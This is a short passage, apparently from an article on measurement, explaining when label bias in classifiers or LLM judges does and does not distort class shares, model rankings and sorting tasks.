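Label bias is harmless for many purposes. A measured class share can't be off by more than the classifier's error rate, so a classifier with 99% accuracy correctly shows whether most reviews are positive unless the true share is between 49% and 51%. Pinterest normally reports its figures uncorrected. Dobi and colleagues recommend applying the correction when the false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share, or when the model's bias is nearly as large as the changes they want to detect.

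A strong bias can also leave rankings unchanged. The judge with recalls of 0.96 and 0.25 would still rank Claude Opus 3 ahead of GPT-4, provided its recalls were the same for both. The main drawback is that the measured gap would be smaller, so detecting it would take about 16 times as much feedback. For some research questions, the risk of a wrong conclusion is also fairly low. In Baumann and colleagues' study, it was as low as 5% for detecting humour.

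The direction of errors also doesn't matter to someone who sorts customer messages into two queues and loses the same few minutes whichever queue a message wrongly lands in.
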